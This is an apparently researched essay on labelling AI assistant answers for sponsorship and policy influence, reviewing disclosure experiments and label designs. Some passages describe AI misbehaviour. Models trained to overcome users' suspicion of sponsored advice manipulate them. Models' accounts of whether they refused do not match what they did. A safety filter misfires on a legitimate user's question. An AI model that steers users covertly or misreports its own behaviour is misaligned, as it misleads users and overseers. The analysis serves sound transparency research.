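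These results suggest that a labelling duty could affect sponsorship and safety rules differently. A company may refuse to let advertisers influence its answers if the alternative is a "Sponsored" label on each one. But it can't responsibly drop a sound safety rule, such as the one against explaining how to poison a reservoir, just to avoid an embarrassing label.

Companies might also avoid the label but keep the influence. In his dissertation, Cain warns that a disclosure requirement can motivate advisers to avoid the technical conditions that trigger it, even when this is costly. Suppose a law required labels whenever a system prompt told an assistant to favour a product. A deployer could remove the instruction and train the model to favour the product instead. Users would then see equally biased answers without a label.

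### Detection, punishment and reputation

Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, found that disclosure can help even when advisers can't avoid the conflict of interest, provided that bad advice has consequences. They paired 101 advisers with 101 investors. The investors predicted the value of an asset, and the advisers earned more if the prediction was high. Unlike the coin-jar estimators, investors could refuse to invest, in which case the adviser got no bonus. Some could also pay to have their adviser fined for bad advice.

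Disclosure alone did not increase advisers' bias. Disclosure combined with the threat of a fine cut bias to about half the level in the groups without disclosure, and investors' predictions became more accurate. The threat had no effect without disclosure, presumably because investors had no reason to suspect their advisers. Only 15% of investors who knew about the conflict chose to impose a fine if they lost money, so advisers seem to have responded to the possibility of a fine.

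Koch and Schmidt also found that disclosure reduced bias when clients got feedback and advisers could build a reputation. Sah later argued that disclosure reduces bias in medicine because doctors work under a norm of putting patients first.

Cain and Banker (2020) reply in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that all these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, so feedback often exposed advice outside that range as a lie. Church and Kuang's system automatically fined every bad adviser whose investor asked for a fine, a limitation they acknowledge. In some of Sah's medical scenarios, advisers knew that the other option was clearly better, while the financial advisers in the comparison could plausibly claim they were sincere. Cain and Banker argue that most conflicted doctors believe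 their own advice, and that neither patients nor regulators can easily prove otherwise.

Cain is defending his own findings here, but the criticism is reasonable. The effect of disclosure on bias seems to depend on whether the client can detect a lie, not on whether the adviser knows the truth. Sah and Loewenstein's advisers knew the exact number of dots but still exaggerated more after disclosure, and their partners had no way to catch them.

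Users can rarely tell whether a chatbot's enthusiastic praise of a water filter is sincere, so they are in much the same position as Cain and Banker's patients. But the company's intentions may be easier to prove than a doctor's, because an instruction to promote the filter is written in the system prompt. An auditor who can read the prompt could show that the bias was deliberate, and a regulator could then penalize the company. This would restore some of the conditions under which Church and Kuang found that disclosure worked.

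*Keeping a Clean Reputation* (Deck and Tracy, 2021) tested reputation in a setting where lies were not obvious. Advisers valued two jars of coins from photographs. They earned 75 cents each time a client selected them and another 50 cents if the client then chose jar A. Clients rated advisers from one to five stars and could see earlier ratings. Clients learned the true value of the jar they chose but only roughly what the other was worth, so advisers could always claim an honest mistake.

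Without disclosure, reputation was enough to make advisers value a jar about the same whether or not it paid them. With disclosure, they valued it about 52 cents higher when it paid them. Clients did not rate advisers lower for this. For any given pair of valuations, clients were even 12 percentage points *more* likely to choose the jar that paid the adviser. They may have wanted to help the adviser, as in the lottery experiment, although here nobody was watching them.

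The experiment had only 36 advisers, and the bias was small. Each extra dollar in the gap between the two valuations changed the probability of a client's choice by about 7 percentage points, so a bias of 52 cents would shift it by less than 4. Advisers also earned most of their income from being selected, and a larger commission might have outweighed their concern for reputation even without disclosure.

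The next table compares how much advisers exaggerated in each experiment. The units differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Experiment | Protection for the client | Without disclosure | With disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin jars (Cain and colleagues) | Little | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| House prices (Cain) | Same adviser in every round | $46,000 | $65,000 |
| Dots, first experiment (Sah and Loewenstein) | None | 29 | 92 |
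| Dots, second experiment (Sah and Loewenstein) | Adviser can refuse the conflict | 62 | 8 |
| Investment (Church and Kuang) | Client can refuse to invest | 20 | 15 (not significant) |
| Investment with fines (Church and Kuang) | Client can also punish bad advice | 20 | 10 |
| Jars with ratings (Deck and Tracy) | Client can choose between rated advisers | None detected | $0.52 |

Disclosure reduced bias when advisers could refuse the conflict of interest or faced a guaranteed fine. It increased bias when advisers could not refuse the conflict, faced no guaranteed fine, and had clients who depended on them. Ratings did not prevent the increase, perhaps because clients treated disclosed bias as normal and did not punish it.

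### Who the adviser is when an assistant speaks

A human adviser has the conflict of interest, hears about the disclosure and writes the advice. With an AI assistant, these roles are split. The filter seller profits from a sale, its staff write the instructions, and a model made by another company writes the answer. Disclosure could license more bias in the seller or in the model, but both effects are still hypotheses.

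Disclosure could have much the same effect within a company as it did in the laboratory. An employee who hesitates to tell a chatbot to play down the free bottled water may hesitate less once every recommendation carries a "Sponsored" label. A label also removes the risk of being caught steering users without telling them, so a company that steered gently because it feared exposure would have less reason for restraint.

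Strategic exaggeration depends even less on psychology, because a company can arrive at it without anyone feeling licensed or thinking about how users discount advice. If sales drop after a label appears, the company can test different instructions until sales recover. The coin-jar advisers had six rounds and little feedback, while a company with a popular chatbot can compare thousands of conversations a day.

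Both mechanisms can apply outside advertising. A notice that a weaker model wrote the answer could make it easier for a developer to send more requests to that model to save money. A notice that an answer omits dangerous details could encourage the developer to omit more, because users know to look elsewhere.

Disclosure may license less bias in AI companies than it did in the laboratory, where the students were anonymous and would never meet their clients again. Journalists, competitors and regulators watch AI companies, and users can ask another assistant the same question. But these pressures work only if people object to disclosed steering, and Deck and Tracy's clients did not object to it.

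A model earns no commission, but it may still steer users differently when its answers are labelled, because its deployer gives it different instructions or because training has rewarded different behaviour. If a company trains a model to maximise sales from conversations in which users see a label, the training will favour phrasing that overcomes their suspicion, such as the book-shopping chatbot's suggestion that sponsorship was a sign of quality. The result would look like strategic exaggeration even if the model had no representation of the label.

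A model might also imitate licensing. Its training data includes a lot of human writing in which people use "buyer beware" to excuse a hard sell, so a prompt saying that users have been warned could make it argue more aggressively. The same prompt could equally make it more careful, if the model associates such warnings with rules about honesty.

### How much extra steering would cancel a label

How much licensing harms users depends on how well the label works. Suppose an assistant's influence is proportional to how strongly it steers users, and a label removes a share *k* of this influence. Users are then worse off with the label if steering grows by a factor of more than 1/(1 − *k*).

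Licensing is a greater danger for weak labels than for strong ones. The "Sponsored" labels on books reduced influence by an estimated 17%, so a 20% increase in steering would cancel their benefit. The card quoting a campaign chatbot's instructions reduced influence by 54%, so cancelling its benefit would take a 2.2-fold increase. In the coin-jar experiment, disclosure increased advisers' exaggeration 2.1-fold. If an AI company increased its steering by a similar amount, users who saw the card would be about as influenced as before disclosure, and users who saw the "Sponsored" labels would be almost 80% more influenced. Real increases might be smaller, since a chatbot that already persuades most of its users has little room to persuade more.

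### What would show licensing

The most direct evidence would be a change in steering after a labelling duty takes effect. Researchers could ask assistants the same questions before and after, remove the labels from the answers, and have people who don't know the dates rate how strongly each answer steers the user. They would need a comparison group because companies often update their models, which could also change the steering. For example, if a sponsor's product appeared in 30% of relevant answers before the duty and 45% afterwards, while its share rose from 30% to 33% in countries without the duty, the duty would account for about 12 percentage points of the increase.

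Studies of doctors show why it may not be enough to measure the average effect of disclosure. Deck and Tracy cite research finding that a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions of several kinds of drug, both branded and generic. But they also cite a study of the 2012 federal law on drug companies' payments to doctors. It found that the average payment barely changed, but fewer doctors were paid and those who were received larger sums. A labelling duty might similarly lead some AI companies to give up sponsorship and others to bias their answers more.

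An increase in policy-influenced answers would not prove that disclosure had licensed more bias. Any broader restrictions after the Fable 5 reversal, for example, could have been a precaution against attackers. Researchers would need to check whether the extra influence served the company's interests, or find internal documents that explained it.

An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could ask product teams to write instructions for a shopping assistant, and tell a random half that users will see a sponsorship label. If that half wrote more aggressive instructions than the other half, expecting the label would be the cause.

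The same approach would work for models and cost less. Researchers could give a model the same sales instructions each time and vary two lines, one stating whether users see a label and the other whether they discount labelled advice. If the model steered users harder only when told that they discount the advice, this would resemble strategic exaggeration. If it steered harder when told that users see a label, even when also told that they ignore it, this would look more like licensing.

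## Label designs compared

The better a label works, the more extra steering it would take to cancel its benefit, and how well it works depends partly on its design. A designer has to choose between a standing banner and a notice on the affected answer, and between naming the rule and describing how it changed the answer. The designer also has to decide whether the notice gives a reason, whether it suggests another source, and whether the model or separate software writes it. Researchers have compared some of these options directly, but only on labels for things other than policy.

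### Naming the rule or its effect

A label can describe an origin, as in "A safety rule applied to this answer", or a consequence, as in "This answer leaves out the toxic dose". *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar distinction in two experiments with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post with a misleading AI-generated picture. Some labels explained how the picture was made, some warned that it could mislead, and some did both. The table shows how much selected labels lowered belief in the post's claim, in standard deviations.

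| Label | Change in belief | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2023 (3,223 people)** | | |
| AI-generated | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| Manipulated | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| False | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| **December 2023 (4,356 people)** | | |
| Altered, and could mislead people | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead people | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

The label "AI-generated" lowered belief even though it describes only the picture's origin, and "Manipulated" lowered it significantly more. In the second experiment, information about origin and a warning about harm each reduced belief, but neither made the other more effective. All these effects are small. If we randomly picked one person who saw the strongest label and one who saw no label, the person who saw no label would believe the claim more about 60% of the time.

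The wording mattered more for what people intended to do. In the first experiment, "Manipulated", "False" and a fourth label, "Artificial", made people less willing to share or like the post, while "AI-generated" had no detectable effect.

Every picture was misleading, so any loss of belief was an improvement. Wittenberg and colleagues point out that researchers still need to test the labels on pictures that don't mislead. This matters for policy labels because most of the text in a shortened answer may be true, and a harsher word such as "manipulated" could simply make people reject more of it.

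Rauchfleisch and Jungherr made a cleaner comparison, because two of their groups saw the same "AI-generated" label and only one also saw the campaign chatbot's instructions. Adding the instructions halved persuasion, and the estimated effect was in the same direction on all 60 policy issues. Among people who saw the label alone, 97.8% remembered it, so they hadn't simply missed it. But the instructions disclosed the chatbot's aim, its method and its orders to conceal the aim, so the experiment can't show which of these made the difference. The instructions also didn't identify anything missing from the chatbot's arguments.

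More detailed labels can have drawbacks. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes earlier research in which detailed notices about AI use in news made readers check sources more often but also trust the news less and subscribe less. For a policy label, the extra checking would be welcome, but the loss of trust would be justified only if the policy had made the answer worse.

A label that marks the affected part may limit that loss. In preliminary interviews for LeeYouk's project, a creator who used AI to extend the edges of magazine pictures worried that a general AI label would make viewers assume the entire post was artificial. LeeYouk therefore built a system in which creators mark the altered region and explain its purpose. When 15 viewers tried it, some approved of a disclosure without trusting what the picture showed, so they could evidently judge the disclosure and the picture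 separately. The study didn't compare the system with an ordinary label, so it doesn't establish that marking regions causes viewers to make this distinction.

### Standing banners and changing notices

A banner is easy to build because it doesn't depend on information about any particular answer. Donabauer and Elsweiler tested one on the AI answers that appear in search results. Kilian (2025) reports in *Full Paper at CIKM 2025* that the banner left people's overall opinions unchanged but made them 83% more likely to challenge the AI's position. Kilian gives no baseline, so the increase could be from 6% to 11% or from 40% to 73%. Whether the extra challenges helped also depends on how often the AI was wrong.

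People who already agreed with the AI explored opposing results much less. They are also the most likely to miss that an answer is one-sided, because nothing in it seems odd to them. When the AI disagreed with people, 41% of their written explanations moved closer to its wording, compared with 14% when they agreed. People can therefore pick up an answer's language even while disputing it. The banners about sycophancy had a clearer effect on how people saw the chatbot than on what they believed.

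Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, compared a fixed display with one that changed during the conversation. Their 246 American participants chatted for ten minutes with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. The display was a circular chart of six traits, each shown on a scale between two opposites, such as sycophantic and honest.

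The readings came from the model's internal activity, not from its words. To find the pattern for sycophancy, the researchers recorded this activity while the model followed instructions to be sycophantic, and again while it followed instructions to be honest. The difference between the two averages is a list of numbers, *v*, that points in the direction of sycophancy. The score for each turn is

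score = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

where *a* is the model's activity at the end of the user's message, just before it replies. The score is high when the activity lies far along the sycophantic direction.

Of the participants, 81 saw no chart, 85 saw a fixed chart calculated from the system prompt, and 80 saw a chart that updated after every message. The updating version also had a history panel and an alert for the trait that had just changed most. Afterwards everyone rated the chatbot on the six traits, and the researchers measured how far these ratings were from the average scores in the conversation. The two groups with charts had smaller errors than the group without (*d* = −0.36), and the updating chart led to smaller errors than the fixed one (*d* = −0.32, p = 0.037). The charts helped mostly with a role-playing chatbot, whose behaviour varied more than an ordinary assistant's.

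Karny and colleagues call this better calibration, but they judged participants' ratings against the scores behind the chart. A participant who remembered the chart would do well even if the chart described the replies badly. One participant called a chatbot "very kind and empathetic" and gave it the top rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score was negative on every turn, so the rating counted as a very large error. But Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies read as supportive, so the participant may well have described them correctly. Nobody measured whether the charts helped people accept good answers and reject bad ones, which is the kind of calibration a policy label needs to improve.

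The experiment also can't separate the value of updating from that of the extra panel and alerts, but it gives some reason to update a notice when a policy's influence changes during a conversation. For example, after a Claude fallback, the weaker model keeps answering until the user switches back, so a notice that appeared only once could soon be out of date.

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) tried out notices on individual answers in ordinary chatbot use. Their browser extension sends each exchange to another AI model, usually from a different company, which checks for 14 kinds of problem, such as flattery and overconfidence. A small marker then appears under the answer. If the model finds a problem, the user can click the marker for an explanation, and the extension highlights the relevant words.

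After two weeks, nearly all of the 45 participants said they were more aware of possible harms from AI, but their behaviour did not necessarily change noticeably. One participant who noticed how often the chatbot flattered them stopped putting "so much emotion" into their messages.

The extension also marks answers in which it has found nothing wrong, so users can tell them apart from answers it never checked. However, users might read "no issues" as a guarantee. None of the 14 categories covers an answer that a company's rule has shortened, and a model given only the conversation has no access to such a rule anyway.

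No experiment has compared the same words in a standing banner and on individual answers, but there is better evidence on placement. When Nassetta and Gross moved YouTube's state-media label from below the video onto the screen, many more people noticed it. Wittenberg and colleagues put their labels in a small banner below the picture, and some participants said they had missed it at first. Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, criticises Google for not displaying warnings about its AI's medical advice prominently enough. However, moving a notice from after an answer to before it may not be enough, since warnings before and after writing both failed in the autocomplete experiment.

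### Reasons and alternatives

Zheng and colleagues varied whether a refusal came with a reason or an alternative. Their 480 participants gave 3,840 sets of ratings on scales from 1 to 7. The next table gives average ratings calculated from the published effects.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Helpfulness | Seemed transparent | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.38 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
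| Vague partial answer | 4.11 | 3.96 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with an alternative | 2.78 | 2.59 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 2.30 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 1.70 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Partial answers cut negative perceptions by more than half only when those perceptions are measured as the increase over a full answer. Frustration, for instance, was 2.85 points higher for a flat refusal than for a full answer, and 1.11 points higher for a partial answer. The frustration rating itself was about a third lower for a partial answer than for a flat refusal.

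Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4o write the partial answers and told it not to mention any refusal or limitation, so the answers gave no sign that anything was missing. When asked how transparent the chatbot seemed about its decisions on what to disclose, participants still rated these answers about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason.

Participants did notice some difference between partial and full answers, rating partial ones 1.34 points less compliant. They rated refusals with a reason 3.39 points less compliant than full answers. But the study used everyday questions, such as the benefits of a balanced diet, and most people can tell when an answer to that is vague. Someone who asks about an unfamiliar solvent is less likely to realise that the answer leaves out the toxic dose.

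A company that chose its design by satisfaction ratings would therefore pick the one that gives users the least information. The experiment didn't test a partial answer with a notice of what it left out. Such a notice might inform users while keeping most of their satisfaction, but it could equally frustrate them as much as an open refusal does.

Adding a reason to a flat refusal raised the transparency rating by about 1.5 points, and adding an alternative raised the helpfulness rating by about 0.9. These ratings reflect how people felt about the reply and don't show that anyone understood it better. A reason could still help users calibrate their trust, because a refusal based on a safety rule calls for a different reaction than one based on a sponsor's instruction.

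An alternative source can supply what the policy left out, which doubting the answer cannot do. Most of the evidence on sources, however, concerns citations for what an answer contains. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reports from earlier experiments that access to sources may help people spot wrong answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they support the answer poorly. *Trust Me on This* (2026) found that naming sources raised trust on factual and technical questions, that people largely ignored sources on subjective ones, and that trust did not always match the quality of the answer. A link in a policy label could also raise trust without good reason if users mistake it for a citation, as some participants did with advertising links in *Ads that Talk Back*. The label should therefore make clear that the link leads to something the answer lacks.

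Few studies have compared different forms of supporting information for checking AI answers, according to *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), so designers have little evidence about which kind of source to offer.

### Who writes the notice

A model can tailor a notice to the user's question, but it rarely mentions policy without instructions to do so. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models. The models did not provide what the user wanted in 77% of replies. Of those replies, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason and only 6% cited the model's rules or guidelines. Some useful alternative material appeared in 39% of them.

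Giving an ethical reason for refusing is fair when someone asks how to stab a person. But if a safety filter mistakes the resident by the river for a poisoner, a reply that it would be wrong to help implies wrongdoing by the resident. It also doesn't disclose that a rule, which may have misfired, withheld the information. Li and colleagues did not test how users react to such replies.

They also found that models' descriptions of their own behaviour often don't match what they do. A model may announce a refusal and then answer the question, or do the reverse. If such announcements were used as policy labels, the first case would be a false alarm and the second a missed case.

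Software that reads a log avoids these mistakes if the policy leaves a record and the company shows it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that the accuracy of a notice about a chatbot's purpose depends on the honesty of the company that writes it, and argue that such notices should be binding and open to audit.

Automatic notices can also be unreliable. Google used to show a banner on some searches when it had little confidence in the quality of the results. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* found that the banner could appear and disappear within a short time, even when the results were very similar. The researchers' models identified 29 to 58 times as many searches with poor results as there were banners. In August 2024 the banners disappeared from the searches they collected, although the average quality of the results had barely changed. People who relied on the banner would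 have had no way to know that its absence no longer meant anything.

### Reworking a vague notice

Suppose the assistant answers the question about the solvent accurately but leaves out the toxic dose, and adds this notice:

> This response may be limited by our policies.

The user can't tell from this whether anything is missing, what it is or whether to doubt the rest. A better notice would be:

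> This answer leaves out how much of the solvent is poisonous. Our safety rules restrict information about toxic doses because people could misuse it. The rules did not change anything else here. A poison centre can tell you what amount is dangerous.

The label should appear where the dose would have been, so that someone who stops reading early still sees it. Some of these changes have more support than others.

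| Change | What supports it |
|---|---|
| "May be limited" becomes "leaves out" | Reasoning. A notice that could appear under any answer carries almost no information about this one. |
| The notice names what is missing | Mostly reasoning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that specific information about a chatbot's purpose worked better than an origin label, but nobody has tested a label that names an omission. |
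| It gives the reason | Evidence from Zheng and colleagues that refusals with reasons seem more transparent, but none that reasons improve calibration. |
| It limits the effect to the dose | Reasoning, though people do seem to extend doubts too far. Hedges on some answers made Kim and colleagues' participants warier of the others. |
| It suggests a poison centre | Indirect evidence. Hedges helped Kim and colleagues' participants, who could look things up. |
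| It appears in the middle of the answer | Evidence that more prominent labels get more attention, but not from chatbots. |
| Software writes it from a log | Reasoning, with some support from the mismatches that Li and colleagues found. |

The sentence saying that the policy affected only the dose is the most useful one for calibration and the hardest to justify. A company can honestly write it if software removed the dose from a finished answer, but not if the model has learned to stay general about poisons, because the same training may have made other sentences vaguer and no log records which ones.

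For a trained rule, a notice tied to the subject may be the best option. Suppose the rule shortens 10% of all answers but 60% of those about poisons. A banner on every answer would have a precision of 10%, while a notice shown only on answers about poisons would have a precision of 60%. The notice could read "On questions about poisons, this assistant often leaves out doses", with the same advice about where to ask. This is less exact than the notice for a single answer, but it doesn't imply that the company knows whether the rule shortened that particular answer.

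### Omissions that can't be described

The notice can safely mention the toxic dose because the user asked for it, and knowing that a toxic dose exists doesn't help anyone poison a river. Other omissions are harder to describe safely because the description can answer the user's question. If someone asks whether a neighbour has a criminal record, they learn the answer from a notice that reads "This answer leaves out two convictions". Similarly, if someone asks whether standard water tests miss any common solvent, they learn that the tests do from a notice that the assistant has withheld a solvent's name.

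A company can avoid this by giving the same notice whether or not it is withholding anything, such as "This assistant does not discuss the criminal records of private individuals". The user learns where the limit is and can look elsewhere, but shouldn't conclude anything about the neighbour, because the notice also appears when the neighbour has no record.

Censorship creates a different problem, because the rule may forbid any mention of the subject. A notice that DeepSeek had left out the reasons for Zhang Zhan's imprisonment would draw attention to those reasons. A company under such a rule might be able to give only a vague notice or none, even on some of the answers that most need a clear one.

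Details about the process can also be sensitive. In LeeYouk's interviews, one person worried that others would misuse published prompts, and an artist regarded prompts as private creative work. AI companies also worry that detailed notices help attackers find the limits of a safeguard.

### Frequent notices

People pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it, an effect called *habituation*. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI disclaimers often repeat the same words whatever the topic or risk, so users may start treating them as background text. Users may also take a sentence such as "this may be inaccurate" as a sign of honesty, in which case the warning could raise trust. Elangovan and colleagues made their notices specific because research on privacy and security warnings had found that people pay less attention to vague, repeated ones.

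There is little direct evidence on AI labels, because most experiments measure a single encounter. Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person one post with an unfamiliar label, and they cite earlier research suggesting that labels have less effect after repeated exposure. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that disclosing a chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect, but they warn that the effect of disclosure may fade as people get used to it. Their participants were new to the disclosure and had only one conversation, so the reduction may be smaller for regular users.

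A hypothetical example shows why the frequency of labels could matter so much. Suppose a label removes 54% of a chatbot's influence the first time someone sees it, and loses a tenth of its remaining effect with each further viewing. After ten more viewings, it would remove only 19%. Someone who has 20 conversations a month would reach that point in about two weeks if every conversation carried the label, but in about ten months if only one in 20 did. Real habituation may be slower or faster. It may also carry over from one kind of notice to another, in which case other disclaimers could weaken a useful policy label.

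A company could save users' attention by labelling only omissions that might change a decision, much like those OpenAI counts as lying by omission. It would then label an answer that leaves out the toxic dose, but not one affected only by a rule about polite tone. The company would have to publish this standard, or users might assume that no policy had affected an unlabelled answer.

Hiding the details behind a link would also make notices less intrusive, but people rarely clicked the "Sponsored" link in *Ads that Talk Back*. Notices should therefore show essential details, such as what is missing and where to find it, without requiring a click.
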